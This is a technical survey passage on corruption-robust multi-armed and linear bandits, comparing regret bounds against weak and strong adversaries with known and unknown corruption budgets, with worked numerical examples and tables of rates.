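The proof requires a unique best action, though Jin and Luo report a conjecture that only the analysis needs this condition. They extend the square-root rate to episodic Markov decision processes in which the learner knows the transitions and the adversary corrupts only the losses.

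### Shrinking the gap without closing it

The lower bound by Zhao and Tan from the previous section matches this square-root rate. Unlike the adversary in the two-arm proof, theirs gains nothing by hiding the gap between two actions completely, because regret is measured on the altered losses and actions with equal losses produce no regret. It has to leave a gap that is too small to detect but large enough for the regret to add up.

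The simplest version has two actions, with mean losses Δ/2 and −Δ/2, and the two environments swap these means. This is both a one-dimensional linear bandit and an ordinary two-armed bandit. Each observed loss is 1 or −1, and the budget counts shifts in the mean. The adversary moves both means towards zero but stops at a distance of 1/(8√n), where n is the length of the attack, so the better action stays better throughout.

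For Δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000:

- The means end up 0.00125 from zero, so the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.0025.
- Each round uses 0.05 − 0.00125 = 0.04875 units of budget, or 487.5 in total.
- The total variation distance between the learner's records in the two environments is below 1/2. The expected numbers of wrong choices in the two therefore add up to at least 5,000, and one environment has at least 2,500.

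| Score | Cost of one wrong choice | Cost of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered losses | 0.0025 | 6.25 |
| True losses | 0.1 | 250 |

Zhao and Tan state only the bound on altered losses, which in general is √n/16. The figure of 250 follows from the same count of wrong choices and is about half the budget, as expected from a linear dependence on the budget. Both numbers are conservative, because the proof bounds the total variation distance by about 0.13, and using that value instead of 1/2 raises them to about 10.9 and 436.

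An adversary with budget C can do this for about 2C/Δ rounds. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of min{√T, √(C/Δ)}/16, valid when C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ². At C = 487.5 the formula gives only 4.4, because it uses C/Δ instead of 2C/Δ to allow for rounding.

Unlike Theorem 4, this bound requires no assumption about the learner's regret without corruption. It also implies that no algorithm can guarantee regret of at most a logarithmic term plus b · Cˣ with x < 1/2 for all horizons and budgets, even if b and an additive constant may depend on the instance.

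Zhao and Tan's own algorithm comes close to the lower bound for finite action sets. Its corruption term grows as √C · Δ^(−129/256), against √C · Δ^(−128/256) in the lower bound, a difference of less than 1% at Δ = 0.1. This comparison ignores constant factors. The factor multiplying log T in the proof is in the billions, so the guarantee is vacuous for a run of 10,000 rounds.

The square-root rate can fail when there are infinitely many actions. It still holds, up to a logarithm, if each action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. A disc doesn't meet this condition, because the gap shrinks with the square of the distance. Zhao and Tan construct another set of actions in the plane that doesn't meet it, on which every policy has regret of order at least C^(2/3) when C is about √T. For T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, C^(2/3) is 100 and √C is about 32, ignoring constants.

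### Reading a paper's definition of regret

Abstracts often use the word "regret" without specifying which rewards it counts. The notation can also mislead, because papers differ on whether the plain symbol stands for the original reward or the altered one.

| Source | Original | Altered | Regret is computed from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | r_S | r | r | altered |
| Gupta and colleagues | R, with mean μ | R̃ | μ | true |
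| Jin and Luo | ℓ′ₜ | ℓₜ | ℓₜ | altered |
| Zhao and Tan | θ | θₜ | θₜ | altered |

In a stochastic problem with corruption, regret is measured in true rewards if its formula contains only fixed quantities, such as the means μ or a constant θ. If the parameter has a time index, it may include the corruption. In Zhao and Tan's paper it does, since θₜ is θ plus the corruption in round t.

The protocol can also determine which rewards count. Lykouris and colleagues specify that the learner both observes and earns the altered reward.

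The order of the maximum and the expectation also matters. If the maximum over actions is outside the expectation, the bound is on pseudo-regret, and lucky runs can offset bad ones. A bound that holds "with probability 1 − δ" applies to single runs, and Theorem 4 restricts bounds of this kind.

If it remains unclear which rewards a paper uses to define regret, the size of the bound may help. A guarantee of order √T at every budget, or of order log T + √C, cannot be for true rewards, because it would contradict the two-arm proof. A guarantee with a term of order C could be for either true or corrupted rewards.

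The definition of C also needs checking. Jin and Luo include the factor of 2 in their C, so a budget of 200 as defined here is C = 400 in their formulas.

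## How the cost grows with the number of arms or dimensions

With two arms, an adversary with budget C can force regret of order C, measured on the true rewards. With more arms, the same budget can force more regret, and how much more depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the learner draws its action. All the bounds in this section assume that the learner knows C, because knowing it does not prevent this extra regret.

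### One good arm among ten

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that the strong adversary can force regret of order dC in a linear bandit with d dimensions. Their proof uses d actions, each a vector with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The reward for one action then gives no information about the others, so the actions behave like separate arms. In environment i, arm i earns 1 and every other arm earns 0, without noise. Whenever the learner pulls arm i, the adversary changes the 1 to a 0. It uses none of its budget on other pulls.

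With d = 10 and C = 100, the adversary can hide the good arm for 100 pulls. A learner that sees only zeros for 500 rounds has pulled at least five of the arms at most 99 times each, by the pigeonhole principle. If the good arm is one of these, the adversary still has budget left, and the learner's regret is at least 401.

A randomised learner may neglect different arms in different runs, but it always neglects at least five of the ten. If the environment is drawn at random, the good arm is therefore neglected with probability at least 1/2. So in at least one environment, regret reaches 401 with probability at least 1/2.

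Counting pairs of arms gives a slightly better lower bound on the average loss. Suppose a learner sees only zeros. In any pair of arms, one reaches its 100th pull first, so the learner has pulled it at least 100 times by the time the other reaches its own 100th pull. Those pulls are wasted in the environment where the slower arm is the good one. There are 45 pairs, so the losses in the ten environments add up to at least 4,500, an average of 450. (In a run of 10,000 rounds, a learner that never pulls some arm 100 times loses far more in that arm's environment.) This bound is nearly exact, because a learner that tests the arms in random order, with 101 pulls each, loses 454.5 on average against this adversary. In general, the average loss is at least C(d − 1)/2, which for d = 2 is the C/2 of the two-arm proof.

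Wang and colleagues prove the same rate, KC, for K independent arms, whatever the size of the good arm's lead, which cancels out as it does with two arms. With ten arms, if the good arm earns 0.2 and the rest earn 0, an adversary with a budget of 100 can hide the good arm for 500 pulls. After 2,500 rounds, at least five of the arms have had no more than 500 pulls, and the proof gives a regret of 500 × 4 × 0.2 = 400.

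### Matching the bound with separate arms

A learner that knows C can match this rate by elimination with widened confidence intervals. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this method for the weak adversary. Wang and colleagues show that it also works against the strong adversary, and they tighten the analysis. After n pulls of an arm, the adversary can shift its average rating by at most C/n. For an arm with gap Δ, that shift is at most Δ/8 once n reaches 8C/Δ. The algorithm therefore drops the arm after on the order of log T/Δ² + C/Δ pulls. Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so corruption adds a term of order C per arm, or KC in total. The earlier analysis gave a bound of order C/Δ per arm, which is five times as large when the gap is 0.2.

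The weak adversary cannot force an extra KC of regret. In the ten-arm example, it uses up its 100 units in 100 rounds because it spends them whether or not the learner pulls the good arm. Liu and colleagues point out that Exp3.P, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, achieves regret of √(KT) + C up to logarithmic factors. Its regret on the altered rewards is of order √(KT) whatever the adversary does, and measuring regret on the true rewards instead adds at most 2C. If the learner only needs the worst-case rate √(KT), it can therefore avoid the KC term in Gupta and colleagues' guarantee, which is also for the weak adversary.

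That argument fails against the strong adversary. It plans to lower the good arm's reward in every round, but the change counts toward C only in rounds when the learner pulls that arm. The good arm's total altered reward can therefore fall by far more than C, so low regret on altered rewards no longer implies low regret on true ones.

### Why linear bandits cost √d against a weak adversary

In a d-dimensional linear bandit, the weak adversary with corruption budget C adds regret of order √d · C, which is more than it adds with separate arms but less than dC. This is because of how a learner estimates an action's reward from ratings of other actions.

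Suppose the learner draws m actions independently from a distribution p. It estimates the reward of an action b by a weighted average of the ratings, in which a rating for action a has weight

w(a) = bᵀG⁻¹a, where G = Σₐ p(a) a aᵀ.

If the adversary changes one rating for action a by c, the estimate moves by c · w(a)/m. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues chooses p to be a G-optimal design, a distribution for which the mean square of w(a) is at most d, whichever action b the learner is estimating. No single weight then exceeds d. This gives two limits on the damage:

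- A strong adversary waits until the learner draws an action with a large weight, and only then spends its budget. It can shift the estimate by up to dC/m.
- A weak adversary commits before the draw, so the average size of the weights is what counts, and that is at most √d. Apart from random fluctuations no larger than ordinary noise, the shift is at most √d · C/m.

Two sets of actions in 100 dimensions show when the √d appears. With 100 separate arms and a uniform p, action b has weight 100 for its own ratings and 0 for all others. The average weight is 1, which is why the cost caused by the weak adversary doesn't grow with K there. If the actions are instead all lists of 100 numbers that are each 0.1 or −0.1, every rating is slightly informative about b, and the average size of the weights is about 8, close to √100.

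The algorithm works in epochs of doubling length. After each epoch, it discards every action whose estimate is too far below the best, allowing for the shift that corruption could cause. Each epoch adds corruption regret of order √d · C against the weak adversary or dC against the strong one, and the number of epochs is logarithmic in T.

Liu and colleagues prove the matching lower bound using a result of Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz about rewards that are only approximately linear. The result relies on the fact that many directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. In 1,000 dimensions, there are 20,000 actions of length 1 whose inner products with each other all lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Random lists of signs, scaled to length 1, have this property with positive probability. If one of the 20,000 is chosen at random as the best action and θ is 0.1 times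 that action, the best action earns 0.1 and every other action earns between −0.02 and 0.02.

The adversary reports 0 for all the other actions and leaves the best one alone. This uses at most 0.02 of its budget per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. The learner sees only zeros until it happens to try the best action, and on average about 7,500 of the 10,000 rounds pass before it does. Each of those rounds adds at least 0.08 to the regret, for a total of about 600. A weak adversary with a budget of 200 thus causes regret of three times its budget. The full √d would be about 32, but fitting in so many actions loses a logarithmic factor, which is large at this scale.

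### The penalty for being predictable

Only a randomized algorithm can achieve the √d rate. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits has regret of order at least d√T + dC in some environment, even against the weak adversary. An adversary can predict a deterministic learner's actions, and the two ways of counting the budget then agree, so the weak adversary can use the strong adversary's attack. In the ten-arm example, a deterministic learner loses more than 400 to a weak adversary with a budget of 100.

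The result affects published algorithms that look almost the same as the randomised one. Bogunovic and colleagues also use an optimal design, but their algorithm uses it only to set how many times to play each action in an epoch. If an implementation plays those actions in a fixed order, its regret against the weak adversary can be of order dC. Liu and colleagues instead sample a new action from the design in every round. A reader who wants the √d guarantee should check that the implementation does this too.

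Deterministic algorithms do better when the corruption is spread evenly than when it is concentrated in a few rounds. Liu and colleagues show that one such algorithm achieves a bound of √d times √(T · Σₜ cₜ(aₜ)²), where the second factor replaces the ordinary corruption budget. Over 10,000 rounds, 10,000 changes of 0.02 make this factor 200, the same as the ordinary budget. With 200 changes of size 1, the ordinary budget is still 200, but the factor rises to 1,414. The attack that exploits the predictability of deterministic algorithms uses concentrated corruption.

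### Changing action sets and changing rewards

Optimal designs require the learner to play the same actions repeatedly, which is impossible in a linear contextual bandit, where the available actions may change every round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) achieves a regret bound of d√T + dC in this setting by giving less weight to the ratings that could do the most harm.

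Their algorithm fits θ by weighted regression. For each chosen action x it computes an uncertainty u, which is large if the learner has seen few similar actions. A corrupted rating for such an action can move the estimate a long way, so the rating gets weight w = min{1, α/u} for some threshold α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the calculation has three steps:

1. A change of size c moves the estimate by at most c · w · u ≤ αc, so the whole budget moves it by at most αC. Setting α = √d/C makes this √d, about the same as the effect of noise.
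2. The regret in a round is then of order √d · u. Over the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most √(dT), which gives regret of d√T.
3. In the other rounds w · u = α, so u = w · u²/α. The sum of w · u² over all rounds is at most of order d, so these uncertainties add up to d/α = √d · C, which gives regret of dC.

Without the weights, the corruption could move the estimate by C instead of √d, and the regret bound would contain a term of order C√T. For C = 100 and T = 10,000, C√T is 10,000, which equals the number of rounds.

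The problem is harder when the true rewards are also adversarial, with a new θₜ in each round. Algorithms for such rewards typically divide each observation by the probability of the action, to make up for how rarely some actions are drawn. If an action has a probability of 1%, a single unit of corruption on it shifts the estimate by up to 100. With a weak adversary this averages out, because the learner draws the action only 1% of the time, but a strong adversary can save its corruption for the rounds when the action is drawn. Liu and colleagues kept the weights under control, but this made the uncorrupted term larger, giving a bound of √(d³T) + dC. They left open whether d√T + dC was possible.

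In October 2026, Di and Gu showed that the regret due to corruption can be kept to order dC, up to logarithms, against a strong adversary, where d is the dimension and C is the total corruption. Their algorithm gives each action a number called a radius, which never decreases. It rescales the estimates so that one unit of corruption moves an action's estimate by at most three times that action's own radius, whichever action the learner has drawn. The total distortion of an action's estimate is therefore at most 3C times its final radius. The algorithm adds a bonus of at least this size to the estimate, so the adversary cannot make the action look worse than it is. A rule for choosing the radii keeps the total regret from the bonuses within the dC bound.

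The table gives the known rates up to constants and logarithms. C is the budget as counted for the adversary in that row.

| Setting | Adversary | Lower bound | Best upper bound | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | weak | √(KT) + C | √(KT) + C | Exp3.P |
| K separate arms | strong | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) + KC | Wang and colleagues |
| Linear, fixed θ | weak | d√T + √d · C | d√T + √d · C | Liu and colleagues |
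| Linear, fixed θ | strong | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | He and colleagues |
| Linear contextual | weak | d√T + √d · C | d√T + dC | He and colleagues |
| Linear contextual | strong | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | He and colleagues |
| Linear, adversarial θₜ | weak | d√T + √d · C | d√T + √d · C | Liu and colleagues |
| Linear, adversarial θₜ | strong | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | Di and Gu |

The upper and lower bounds differ only for contextual bandits with a weak adversary. The algorithm of He and colleagues cannot close this gap because it is deterministic, always picking the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Liu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a randomised algorithm can.

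The rows for the weak and the strong adversary are not always comparable, because the two models count the same attack's budget differently. For example, the botnet that attacks one answer whenever the service shows it has a budget C of 100 in the strong count and up to 10,000 in the weak count. With d = 100 and a weak count of 10,000, the corruption term is dC = 10,000 in the strong guarantee and √d · C = 100,000 in the weak one, so the strong guarantee is better here even though its factor is larger.

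### Rates without fast algorithms

Some of these rates come from algorithms that are infeasible on large problems. The method of He and colleagues is efficient because it only requires a regression in each round. Di and Gu's algorithm for adversarial rewards, however, handles a finite list of actions, so it needs a fine grid to cover a continuous set. In ten dimensions, a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10²⁰ points. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach d√T + dC for general action sets.

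Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the same problem, with a bound of d³√T + d^(5/2) · C. For d = 10, T = 10,000 and C = 100, this is about 132,000 ignoring constants, compared with 2,000 for the optimal rate. In each round, their algorithm for the weak adversary has to find a distribution that depends on a bonus, which in turn depends on the distribution. Such a distribution always exists but may be hard to compute. A version that avoids this step has a corruption term of d√(log T) · C instead of √d · C.

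### When a known budget costs more than linearly

In all of these settings, the loss from corruption is proportional to C once d or K is fixed, but this is not true of pricing. In *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search*, a seller sees a product's features, posts a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The seller loses the difference if the price is below the buyer's value, and the whole sale if it is above. The adversary can flip the buyer's answer in C rounds. Even a seller who knows the adversary's strategy has expected regret of order √(CT).

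The proof uses two environments. In one, every product is worth 0.5 and the adversary does nothing. In the other, every product is worth 1, and the adversary reports "not sold" for any price above 0.5 until it has done so √(CT) times. The adversary's budget is random, as described earlier, and averages C. With C = 200 and T = 10,000, the adversary has a budget of 1,414 in the second environment, which occurs with probability about 14%.

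The seller can learn which environment it faces only by pricing above 0.5 in more than 1,414 rounds. With 86% probability, products are worth 0.5, and doing this loses 0.5 each time, or 707 in total. With 14% probability, products are worth 1, and a seller that prices above 0.5 less often loses at least 0.5 in each of the other 8,586 rounds, or about 4,293 in total. Either strategy loses about 607 on average, three times the average budget.

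This happens because the loss jumps when the price exceeds the buyer's value. A price even slightly too high loses the entire sale, so every test of whether the value is higher adds a fixed amount of loss. If the loss were instead the distance between the price and the value, as when a doctor looks for the right dose, the learner could guess just above 0.5 in every round with almost no loss, and the adversary would have to spend budget each time to keep up the deception. The adversary's budget would run out after 1,414 rounds, with a total loss to the learner of about 707. This would happen only 14% of the time, so the average loss is 100, half the average budget. For this smoother loss, the paper gives an algorithm whose corruption term is of order C log T.

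Once the paper's pricing algorithm has a narrow estimate of a product's value, it sells at the lower end and posts the upper end once every τ rounds as a check. The checks cost about T/τ in lost sales. Each corrupted answer can mislead the seller for about τ rounds, so C of them can cost about Cτ. A seller who knows C can set τ = √(T/C), about 7 in the example, which makes both terms √(CT) and matches the lower bound. The seller also has a loss that occurs even without corruption, and it grows with the number of product features.

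The proof depends on the budget being an average. If the adversary could never flip more than 200 answers, offering the high price 201 times would reveal the product's value at a cost of about 100. But a rough count suggests that the seller can still lose much more under a hard limit when there are many different products. Suppose the seller offers each of 100 products 100 times, and their features are so different that learning the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. All are worth 0.5, except perhaps 14 that the adversary has picked at random, which are worth 1. With 200 flips, the adversary can hide the value of all 14 even if the seller tests each one 14 times at the high price. Testing every product 15 times costs about 750 if none is worth more than 0.5, and testing less risks losing about 700 on the hidden ones. Both figures are again about √(CT)/2.

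## The cost of not knowing the budget

A learner that knows the budget C knows when it can stop testing an action that looks bad. If the adversary can hide a good action for 100 pulls, 101 pulls are enough to expose it. A learner that doesn't know C has no such stopping point. Long tests waste rounds on actions that really are bad, which raises regret even when nobody attacks. Short tests let an adversary with a larger budget than expected hide the best action for the rest of the run. Every algorithm faces this trade-off against a strong adversary, but a learner that randomises can largely avoid it against a weak one.

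### Low regret without corruption, little protection with it

Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if any algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, and R is at most T/16, then a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can force it to have regret proportional to T. The proof uses two answers, A and B, and ratings without noise.

1. In the clean environment, A earns 0.25 and B earns 0.125. Each showing of B adds 0.125 to the regret, so the algorithm shows B at most 8R times.
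2. In the second environment, A still earns 0.25, but B earns 0.375 and is the better answer. Now each showing of A adds 0.125.
3. Whenever the learner shows B in the second environment, the adversary lowers the rating from 0.375 to 0.125. This uses 0.25 of the budget, so a budget of 2R pays for 8R showings.
4. Give the learner the same random choices in both environments. It sees the same ratings and makes the same choices, so it shows B at most 8R times and the budget never runs out.
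5. The learner therefore shows A at least T − 8R times in the second environment, and its regret is at least (T − 8R)/8.

For T = 1,000,000 and R = 10,000, the learner shows B at most 80,000 times. An adversary with a budget of 20,000 can hide B's true quality throughout, so the regret is at least 920,000 × 0.125 = 115,000, compared with 125,000 for a learner that never shows B.

If an algorithm has lower regret in the clean environment, an adversary needs less corruption to cause high regret. If the clean regret R is 2,000, a corruption budget of 4,000 is enough to raise the regret to at least 123,000.

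If the original guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, the conclusion does too, because the two runs are identical whenever the guarantee holds for the clean run.

The printed proof has a small gap because it changes the second action's feature vector between the environments, even though a learner in a linear bandit sees the feature vectors before the first round. He et al. close the gap by keeping the actions fixed and changing the unknown vector θ instead, as in the steps above, without changing any of the numbers.

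The proof fails for a learner that is given the budget C. If C is 20,000, the learner can show B 80,001 times, which guarantees an honest rating if B is the better answer. In the clean environment, this adds about 10,000, or C/2, to its regret. If C is zero, it can skip the tests and incur almost no regret. A learner that isn't given C has to choose one amount of testing for both cases.

Noise makes little difference. Suppose the ratings are 0 or 1 and the numbers above are their means. The adversary can thin B's ratings by keeping each 1 with probability 1/3 and changing the rest to 0, which alters a rating by 0.25 on average. Over 80,000 showings, the total change averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 120, so a budget of 20,500 is enough in more than 99.9% of runs. The limit also applies to generalised linear bandits, which Kim and colleagues study, because linear bandits are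 a special case. In the generalised setting, the mean reward is a fixed function of the inner product with θ. For other reward distributions, the adversary can use their percentile attack instead of thinning.

### More actions make the attack cheaper

With more actions, the learner has to divide its tests among them. He et al. show that in d dimensions, a budget of order R/d is then enough to force linear regret.

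The clean environment has one action that earns 1/4 and d − 1 actions that earn 1/8. If expected regret is at most R, the learner pulls the inferior actions at most 8R times in total on average. At least one of them therefore gets at most 8R/(d − 1) pulls on average and, by Markov's inequality, at most 16R/(d − 1) pulls with probability at least 1/2. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can work out which action this is. In the second environment that action earns 3/8, and the adversary hides the difference by lowering the reward by 1/4 on each pull. With probability at least 1/2, a budget of 4R/(d − 1) is enough to do this every time the learner pulls the action.

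For d = 11, R = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, the learner pulls the neglected action at most 16,000 times with probability at least 1/2. The adversary needs a budget of 4,000, a fifth of what it needed with two answers and a high-probability guarantee. In at least half of all runs the regret is at least 984,000/8 = 123,000, so the expected regret is at least 61,500.

The theorem has three conditions:

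- R must bound the expected regret on every uncorrupted problem in the class. A guarantee for a single problem is not enough, because the learner might then ignore the inferior actions for reasons specific to that problem.
- 16R/(d − 1) must be well below T. Otherwise the learner may test the neglected action often enough to exhaust the budget.
- The class must allow θ to have a length of about √d/8. A class that caps the length at 1 excludes the printed construction beyond 53 dimensions.

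The third condition is easy to remove. Subtracting 1/8 from every mean leaves all the gaps unchanged and keeps the length of θ below 0.3 in any dimension.

This limit is tight up to constants and logarithms. The weighted-regression algorithm of He and colleagues, run with an assumed budget of R/d, has regret of order R at every actual budget up to R/d. No algorithm with the same regret without corruption can tolerate a budget of higher order.

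### Which exponents are possible

Many papers state their guarantees as powers of T and C. Wang and colleagues use the same attack to work out which combinations of powers can hold, for a fixed number of arms and a learner that doesn't know C.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β at every budget C, with 1/2 ≤ α < 1. With C = 0 its regret is of order T^α, so an attack with a budget of order T^α can force regret of order T. The guarantee must still hold at that budget, so T^α + T^(αβ) must be at least of order T. Since α < 1, this requires β ≥ 1/α.

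A guarantee of the form T^α · C^β would require zero regret when C = 0, which no algorithm can achieve, so we apply it only when C is at least 1. Regret without corruption is then at most of order T^α, and the same attack applies. At a budget of T^α, the guarantee equals T^(α + αβ). The attack forces this exponent to be at least 1, so β must be at least 1/α − 1.

| α | Smallest β in T^α + C^β | Smallest β in T^α · C^β | T^α for T = 1,000,000 |
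|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 31,600 |

The last column shows the regret that each choice allows without corruption. Up to constants, the same number is the corruption budget at which regret can become linear in T. A designer who wants √T, the best rate without corruption, has to accept the C² in the first row. Accepting T^(2/3) instead makes the tolerable budget ten times larger at this horizon.

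### How algorithms arrive at C²

The phased elimination algorithm of Wang and colleagues, PE-WR, achieves regret of √(KT) + KC² without knowing C. Each phase is twice as long as the one before and allows for half as much corruption. The allowance starts above C, and the adversary can make the algorithm eliminate the best arm only once the allowance drops below C. By then a phase lasts about T/C rounds or more, so each arm gets many pulls and the adversary cannot shift its average observed reward far.

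With T = 1,000,000 rounds, K = 5 arms and a corruption budget of C = 100, and ignoring constants, the first vulnerable phase has about 10,000 rounds, or 2,000 per arm. Using the whole budget on one arm shifts its average by 100/2,000 = 0.05, so the algorithm may eliminate the best arm in favour of one that is 0.05 worse. Over the nearly one million remaining rounds, this adds about 50,000 to the regret, or KC².

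Bogunovic and colleagues introduced this scheme for linear bandits. Their theorem requires the budget to be at most √T / (4d(log log d + 18) log T). With d = 5 and T = 1,000,000, the limit is less than 0.2, which is not enough to change one thumbs-up to a thumbs-down.

Their experiments use much smaller constants. With 5 dimensions, 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150, attacking from the first round is a poor strategy because the early allowances are large. The attack therefore starts in the first phase whose allowance is below 150. By the end, the phased algorithm's average regret is similar to that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms without protection. In the worst two of ten runs, however, the regret of the standard algorithms keeps growing linearly, while that of the phased algorithm levels off.

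Wang and colleagues also try model selection. Their algorithm MS-SE-WR keeps about log T copies of a robust algorithm, each with a different assumed budget (2, 4, 8 and so on), and a master algorithm selects which copy acts. The regret is of order KC√T with Exp3.P as the master and √(KC) · T^(2/3) with CORRAL. These match the smallest possible exponents in the product form for α = 1/2 and α = 2/3, respectively.

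The table compares these guarantees for T = 1,000,000, leaving out K, constants and logarithms. The last two columns are for a much simpler method, which runs the known-budget algorithm with a fixed guess of the budget. Its guarantee is √T plus the guess, as long as the guess is high enough.

| True budget | PE-WR | Exp3.P master | CORRAL master | Guess of 1,000 | Guess of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
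| 10 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 464 | 216,000 | 464,000 | 215,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 5,000 | none | none | 707,000 | none | 11,000 |

Among the three adaptive methods, PE-WR has the smallest bound up to a budget of about T^(4/9), which is 464 here. Above that, the CORRAL version has the smallest bound until it reaches T at a budget of T^(2/3), or 10,000. The Exp3.P version has a smaller bound than the CORRAL version below T^(1/3), or 100, but PE-WR's is smaller still. Wang and colleagues give the same thresholds in a remark, although its formulas differ from those in their theorem.

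A fixed guess of √T gives a regret bound of 2√T at every budget up to √T, which is never more than twice the PE-WR bound and often far below it. Above √T, neither method guarantees anything. An algorithm can therefore avoid the C² loss at moderate budgets. Its regret can stay near √T until the budget reaches √T and then jump to order T, and a bound of the form √T + C^β needs β ≥ 2 to cover that jump.

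This also settles whether an unknown budget between T^(1/4) and √T must raise the regret above the uncorrupted rate, a question Bogunovic and colleagues left open. In a fixed dimension it need not, because with a guess of √T for the budget, the algorithm of He and colleagues has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, at all budgets up to √T.

These are comparisons of worst-case bounds. An adaptive method may lose less in practice when the budget exceeds the guess, but none of the theorems implies this.

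### A weak adversary has to pay for every round

In the two-answer proof, the adversary uses none of its budget when the learner shows A. A weak adversary can't do this, because it has to fix its alterations before the draw. If the learner randomises, it might show B in any round, so hiding B for the whole run takes 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 250,000 of budget instead of 20,000. The learner then loses up to 125,000, half the budget, as in the original two-arm proof.

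Exp3.P and the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues therefore keep the extra regret linear in C against the weak adversary without knowing C. So does the subsampling method of Lykouris and colleagues, which rarely uses the most cautious copies of the algorithm. It works because a weak adversary, unlike a strong one, can't aim its corruption at the rounds that use those copies.

For linear contextual bandits, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) developed a model selection method called COBE. He and colleagues report that, combined with their own algorithm, it gives regret of order d√T + dC for an unknown budget, the same as for a known one. This depends on several conditions:

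- The adversary is weak, with C counted as the weak adversary's budget.
- The underlying algorithm is already robust when its assumed budget is high enough.
- The combined algorithm randomises. Against a deterministic learner, the weak adversary can use the strong adversary's attack at the original price of 2R.

The last condition matters when the algorithm of He and colleagues is used alone. That algorithm is deterministic, so its regret can be linear even against a weak adversary if the true budget is too far above the guess.

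The right model for the help service depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose fake accounts submit 2% of a million questions. Each account has to ask its question before it sees which answer the service shows, so every fake question counts towards the attacker's budget, whichever answer appears. The attacker is therefore a weak adversary with a budget of at most 20,000. With two possible answers, Exp3.P has regret of order 1,400 + 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the service doesn't need to estimate the number of fakes. Now suppose an intruder can edit stored ratings after seeing which answer each one belongs to, with changes totalling 20,000. The intruder is a strong adversary and can force the loss of 115,000 on a learner with R = 10,000.

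### When the contexts do the testing

The impossibility proof needs an action that the learner rarely observes. Some contextual problems have no such action, because taking any action gives the learner information about all the others.

Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy algorithm that doesn't know C. It fits θ by ordinary least squares and always picks the action that currently looks best. They assume that small random perturbations of the contexts make even the greedily chosen actions vary in every direction. The number λ₀ measures how much these actions vary in the direction where they vary least.

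After t rounds, the learner then has information proportional to λ₀t in every direction. A strong adversary with budget C can shift the estimate of θ by at most about C/(λ₀t), and this error shrinks as uncorrupted data accumulates. Summing over the rounds gives regret of order (√(dT) + C log T)/λ₀, up to logarithms in the first term. The regret from corruption grows linearly in C, even though the learner doesn't know the budget and the adversary is strong.

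The guarantee weakens quickly as the perturbations get smaller. For Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation η, the corruption term is of order C(log T)²/η². With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 19,000 per unit of budget, ignoring constant factors.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one simulation with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the most damaging attack reverses the sign of θ. Under this attack, regret is still growing linearly at the end without perturbations, but is nearly flat with η = 0.5. Another experiment uses 30 films drawn at random from a catalogue of 1,682 as the contexts in each round, with a budget of 150 over 20,000 rounds and no added perturbations. The greedy algorithm recovers here too, presumably because the films already differ enough. Bogunovic and colleagues don't claim that their attacks are the strongest possible, so a stronger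 one might still cause linear regret.

### Certainty costs extra in pricing

Even against a weak adversary, not knowing the budget can make learning harder if the guarantee must hold with very high probability. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* proves this for a seller who posts prices and learns only whether each buyer accepts. Here, C is the number of rounds with corrupted answers, and d is the number of product features.

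A seller who knows C can keep regret to order Cd + d² log T. For a seller who doesn't, the paper gives an algorithm with regret of order Cd + d² log T + d log T · log(T/δ), with probability 1 − δ. In the second case, the adversary must decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws a price, though it can choose the false answer afterwards. With one feature and δ = 1/T, the part of the regret that doesn't depend on C rises from order log T to order log² T. For T = 1,000,000, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 191, before constants.

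The paper's lower bound shows that this increase is unavoidable. An algorithm that does not know C cannot guarantee regret of O(C) + o(log² T) with probability 1 − 1/T at every budget. Here o(log² T) is any term that becomes negligible compared with log² T as T grows. The bound holds even if the seller randomises, all products have the same value, and the adversary fixes the attacked rounds before the run begins. The proof compares a clean market, in which every product is worth 1/2, with a corrupted one in which every product is worth 1.

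1. In the clean market, every price above 1/2 loses a sale worth 1/2. These prices are also the only ones that could reveal a value of 1, so they serve as tests. If regret is below order log² T, so is the number of tests.
2. Divide the run into periods, each ending at a fixed multiple of the round before it began. About log T periods fit, so at least one has few tests, less than a small multiple of log T, with probability close to 1/2 or more.
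3. Suppose s rounds come before that period. In the corrupted market, the adversary attacks all s of them and another s rounds picked at random within the period, for a budget of 2s. In an attacked round it reports a sale only if the price is at most 1/2.
4. With so few tests, the random attacks cover all of them with probability at least 1/√T, far more than the permitted 1/T. The seller then keeps posting low prices, and the period is long enough for the resulting loss to exceed the guarantee.

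In a rough count, the two logarithms come from the number of tests needed per period and the number of periods, both of which grow like log T. If the adversary attacks one in eight rounds of a long period, it covers all n tests with probability about 8^(−n), so the seller needs about seven tests to push this probability below one in a million.

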